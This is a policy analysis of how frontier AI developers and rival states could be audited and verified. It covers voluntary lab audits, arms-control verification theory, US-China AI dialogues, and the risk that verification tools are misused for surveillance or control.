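OpenAI told NPR that there is also no agreed standard for an embedded assessment. Financial auditors have detailed rules on how much evidence is enough and when to refuse approval, while AI auditors negotiate much of this for each job. METR has proposed some minimum terms, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions and limits on access. According to The Decoder, METR also wants companies to log misbehaviour by AI agents systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the investigations.

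These proposals would standardise how auditors work. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a pass, and that is a political choice about how much risk the public should bear. Auditors can measure how often a model gives dangerous answers, but they have no special authority to decide whether a rate of 20 in 10,000 is acceptable.

### When the company can end the audit

Both companies' arrangements are voluntary. They follow from public promises and from the September accord with President Trump.

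Suppose there are ten frontier developers and two of them are hiding a serious problem. If every developer had to allow an audit, auditors who catch such problems 80 percent of the time would probably find at least one of the two. If those two developers can refuse and do, the auditors will find neither, however good their methods are. Refusal would not be strong evidence against them, because an honest developer might also refuse an audit to protect its secrets.

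A company's power to stop an audit also affects the audits it allows. The company can offer a narrow scope, and an auditor may accept it because the alternative is to see nothing. If the first results are worrying, the company can decline to answer further questions or not renew the agreement. In August, OpenAI instead invited METR back twice and supplied much more data, but METR could not have insisted on either.

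An inspectorate with legal powers could choose the questions, demand the records and return without an invitation. Refusing it entry would itself be a breach, as refusing access to a model already is under the EU's AI Act. The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside American developers.

One advantage of voluntary audits is speed. METR's team was inside OpenAI within three weeks of the attack, while California's lawsuit came four months after it. Lawmakers could keep that advantage and still discourage companies from ending audits. A company listed on an American stock exchange must announce within four business days that it has changed its financial auditor and disclose any recent disagreements with the old one. The departing auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule for AI developers would need no new inspectorate,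 and the public would at least learn when a developer had dismissed an auditor.

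## Would rival states accept being checked?

A government can order a company to accept an audit, but nobody can order the United States or China to let inspectors in. Each would have to decide that inspecting the other is worth being inspected itself.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to limiting arms is that inspections thorough enough to prove a state's compliance can also make the state easier to attack. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles, for example, may also learn how to attack the base. Fear of secret cheating cannot explain the shortage of agreements by itself, because without this risk a state could prove its compliance by opening its territory.

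For a deal to work, monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the state doing the monitoring would gain by breaking the deal and exploiting what it has learned. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, even though a deal would leave both states better off.

Coe and Vaynman express the first condition as an inequality. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, it is:

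[*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)] × *V* ≥ *s* × *P* − *C*

Here *s* is the chance that a period of cheating succeeds, *d* is the chance that monitors notice the cheating if it has not yet succeeded, *V* is the value of the deal, *P* is the prize for successful cheating and *C* is its cost. The left side is a cheating state's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

Suppose the deal is worth 20 units to a state, and cheating costs 1 unit and has a 10 percent chance of winning a lead in AI worth 100. To deter cheating, monitors need at least a 39 percent chance of detecting an attempt. If the lead is worth 200 units, they need a 94 percent chance, and above 210 even perfect monitoring is not enough. Whether monitoring can deter cheating therefore depends heavily on whether a lead in AI would last, which nobody knows.

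Several attempts at arms control have failed because they did not meet the second condition. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections although it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured other governments, and this failure contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful agreement of that period limited only the largest warships, which spies could count.

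Most Cold War arms agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. The gate inspections at Votkinsk were an exception that let the Americans measure a missile without seeing inside the factory.

### Where do AI data centres fit?

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to explain why some technologies are easier to control than others. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and the second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The paper applies these variables to 24 military technologies.

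| | Few other uses | Many military and civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals with limited access |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: deals with intensive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no deals |

The bottom-right group is the "dead zone", where monitors need close access to detect a breach, but that access exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

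The military and civilian uses of AI data centres seem hard to tell apart. Racks of chips look alike, and an operator can switch them to another job without rebuilding anything. Vaynman and Volpe list quick conversion among the things that make a technology's uses hard to distinguish. The same data centre may also serve shoppers, scientists and an intelligence agency.

Governments could bring data centres partly out of the dead zone. Network taps and recomputation would make it easier to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work. Keeping military computing at separate sites, as Harack and colleagues advise for advanced weapons, would reduce what inspectors could learn by accident. A rule that covered only the largest training sites would leave most civilian computing alone, and would probably be closer to the nuclear case, where states have accepted intensive inspections, than a rule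 on AI in general would be.

### Better monitoring can reveal more secrets

In August 2026, Daley argued in War on the Rocks that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint secretariat monitor them. Both could keep developing AI and would only have to give each other warning, which is easier to accept than a limit. But a country that expected to gain a lasting lead would have little reason to join.

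To check a declaration, the secretariat might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. That information could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

AI tools would help the secretariat spot undeclared runs, but they would also help it infer secrets from harmless-looking records. A series of routine reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A state would have to consider what better tools might extract from the same records in ten years. If it handed over less for that reason, more doubt would remain about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement in the other country could use that doubt to demand more access.

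Daley concludes that a monitoring system needs "filterability", meaning that it must separate evidence of compliance from all other information and let the inspected state confirm what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A promise to ignore the other information would not be enough.

It is hard to report that a rule was kept without revealing anything else, because even the timing of a report can carry information. If the example developer's equipment sends "rule kept" after every training run, the verifier also learns how often the developer trains. Sending the message on the first of every month instead avoids revealing this.

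Harack and colleagues at Oxford and Baker and colleagues at RAND are more hopeful, because confidential computation, which releases only a test's result, could do much of this filtering. A more thorough test would then not have to reveal more information.

This works well for code and weights, which are probably the most valuable secrets in a data centre. It does less to hide a country's total computing capacity, since inspectors would still count chips and compare power readings. Daley also thinks it is unproven that any filter could withstand a determined state.

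### How much doubt is acceptable?

Even a good system would leave some doubt, and engineers cannot decide how much a government should accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they could also be used for spying. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate.

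Science could not settle how many visits were enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose instruments record 100 suspicious tremors a year, ten of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits have a 27 percent chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven have a 53 percent chance. Neither chance is obviously high enough. The two governments also disagreed about other matters, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection.

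False alarms are another source of doubt, and Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that there are none. As an illustration, suppose that an AI treaty covers 500 data centres, that all of them are honest, and that monitoring wrongly flags 2 percent of them each year:

500 × 0.02 = 10 false accusations a year

The chance of a year without a false alarm would be about one in 25,000. To average fewer than one a year, the system would need an error rate below 0.2 percent. A treaty therefore needs a private stage in which technical staff can investigate an alarm before any government makes an accusation. American and Soviet experts settled the scanner dispute at Votkinsk in much this way.

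Some American critics worry more about real breaches that go unpunished. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that the United States is typically reluctant to act on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process, and so keeps observing an agreement long after the opponent has stopped. Daley's proposal that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach, and on its consequences, would make it harder to let violations go unpunished, though it could not force a government to act.

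### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments began talking about AI at a bad time for arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement.

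The United States and China went further in Washington in September. The White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed both, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that neither comes with verification or enforcement. She calls them confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation.

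The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

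An incident channel is useful only if governments know about incidents. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a November article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, notes that no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. China's government has more power over companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the country's best experts work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models.

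Communication in a crisis also depends on both states answering calls. Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

That article describes a more detailed plan by experts from the two countries, which Brookings published in September as *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

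The plan consists mainly of rules of conduct, despite the comparison with nuclear safeguards. A hotline needs no inspectors, and they would find it extremely hard to check a promise about who controls a military system. Neither government has publicly endorsed the plan.

### Why each side distrusts the other

Chinese officials already treat some American technology as a possible means of spying. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors. *How the US and China Can Step Back* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that in 2026 the authorities told Chinese users to avoid Anthropic's models, saying that flaws in them allowed American surveillance.

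If Congress requires location checks on chips to enforce export controls, China will have good reason to distrust the same feature when it is used to verify a treaty. Beijing also argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers.

The American doubts are about whether China would comply and whether restraint would put the United States at a disadvantage. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models through distillation, probably with their government's knowledge. China called the accusation "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Trump has warned that broad restraints could hand China an advantage.

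A dispute over copying suggests how an American government would interpret ambiguous evidence, but it does not show that China would break a treaty it had signed.

Experts in each country disagree about how much to attempt. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the dialogue should aim for agreements that place some constraints on both countries' AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this treats the talks as an arms-control negotiation, which asks too much of them. In China, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University names verification and a lack of strategic trust as obstacles to cooperation on AI and nuclear weapons. His essay in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, recommends starting with less sensitive subjects.

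Rival states may be able to cooperate on verification research. For *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) brought Chinese and Western researchers together to examine how the two countries could turn broad goals into claims they can check. The paper discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and how to develop tools that both sides trust. If the two sides developed equipment jointly, each could look for backdoors before it had to rely on the equipment, though this would not remove every suspicion.

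### Who should do the checking?

The two countries could check each other, create an international body, or rely on national regulators that follow common rules.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The two states check each other | Fewest parties to satisfy, and fewest people with access to secrets | Every accusation comes from a rival |
| A new international body | Can cover many countries and judge disputes | Slow to create, and more people handle secrets |
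| National regulators under common rules | Foreign inspectors need not enter | Each state must trust the other's regulator |

Mutual checking could grow out of the present talks. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with technical, industry and cybersecurity representatives, adapted from existing military talks between the two countries. But China and the United States could not check everything by themselves, because other countries host chips and cloud services that either might use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a wider coalition led by the two. It would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but allow current, safe uses of AI.

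A new international body, such as the one the Uppsala researchers propose, could use inspectors from countries outside the rivalry. It is unlikely to be created while the US government opposes a global regulator. The South China Morning Post reported that the head of the UN's disarmament research institute considers even a global convention on military AI unrealistic at present. He would prefer the United States and China to discuss a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define.

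National regulation is the easiest place to start. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls its version "AI safety in parallel", in which each country strengthens its own safety work and shares selected information about threats and how to test for them. Britain's position combines national action with common principles. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. His office said Britain would pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China.

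A common rule is difficult because regulators in different countries have different powers. According to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, China relies on officials with inspection powers, and its rules give independent evaluators no right to stay inside a laboratory during development. A common rule would mean little if one country enforced it through officials and the other through evaluators invited by companies, unless both had to produce the same evidence.

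Rival states can probably rely on each other's national regulators when sharing test methods and incident reports, where a false statement does limited damage. Under a cap on training compute, they would need to check each other directly, because each would fear that the other's regulator was protecting a secret programme. In a book on how adversaries design arms agreements, Vaynman finds that political upheaval can make a deal possible. States that expect deception then take a calculated risk on intensive verification, while those with earlier informal understandings choose light monitoring. The United States and China look more like states that expect deception, so light monitoring may not satisfy them even if it is easier to negotiate.

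### When verification becomes a means of control

Verification tools can also serve purposes unrelated to the agreement, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that people could use them to do harm. A register of chip locations could help a military choose targets. Records of who rents chips could help a government watch researchers or companies it dislikes. If a chip stops working without a renewed licence, whoever controls the licence can threaten the chip's owner with a shutdown.

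MacCarthy describes how US officials have already used export controls as an unofficial licensing system to decide which American models the public may use. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to fund verification technology without creating a regulatory system that could concentrate power in a few firms. They would limit intervention to activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and avoid putting cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage.

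The safeguards proposed for treaties mostly limit what one party can do alone. In Daley's design, a jointly governed secretariat receives only specified records, and the inspected state can check what happens to them. Under the FlexHEG design, a majority vote on chip licences would stop any single country from switching off another's chips. That would not reassure a country that expected the majority to side with its rival.

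A state would have much less to fear from letting a rival help run equipment that can report a breach but cannot shut down a chip. Such equipment would, however, leave punishment to governments, which may hesitate.
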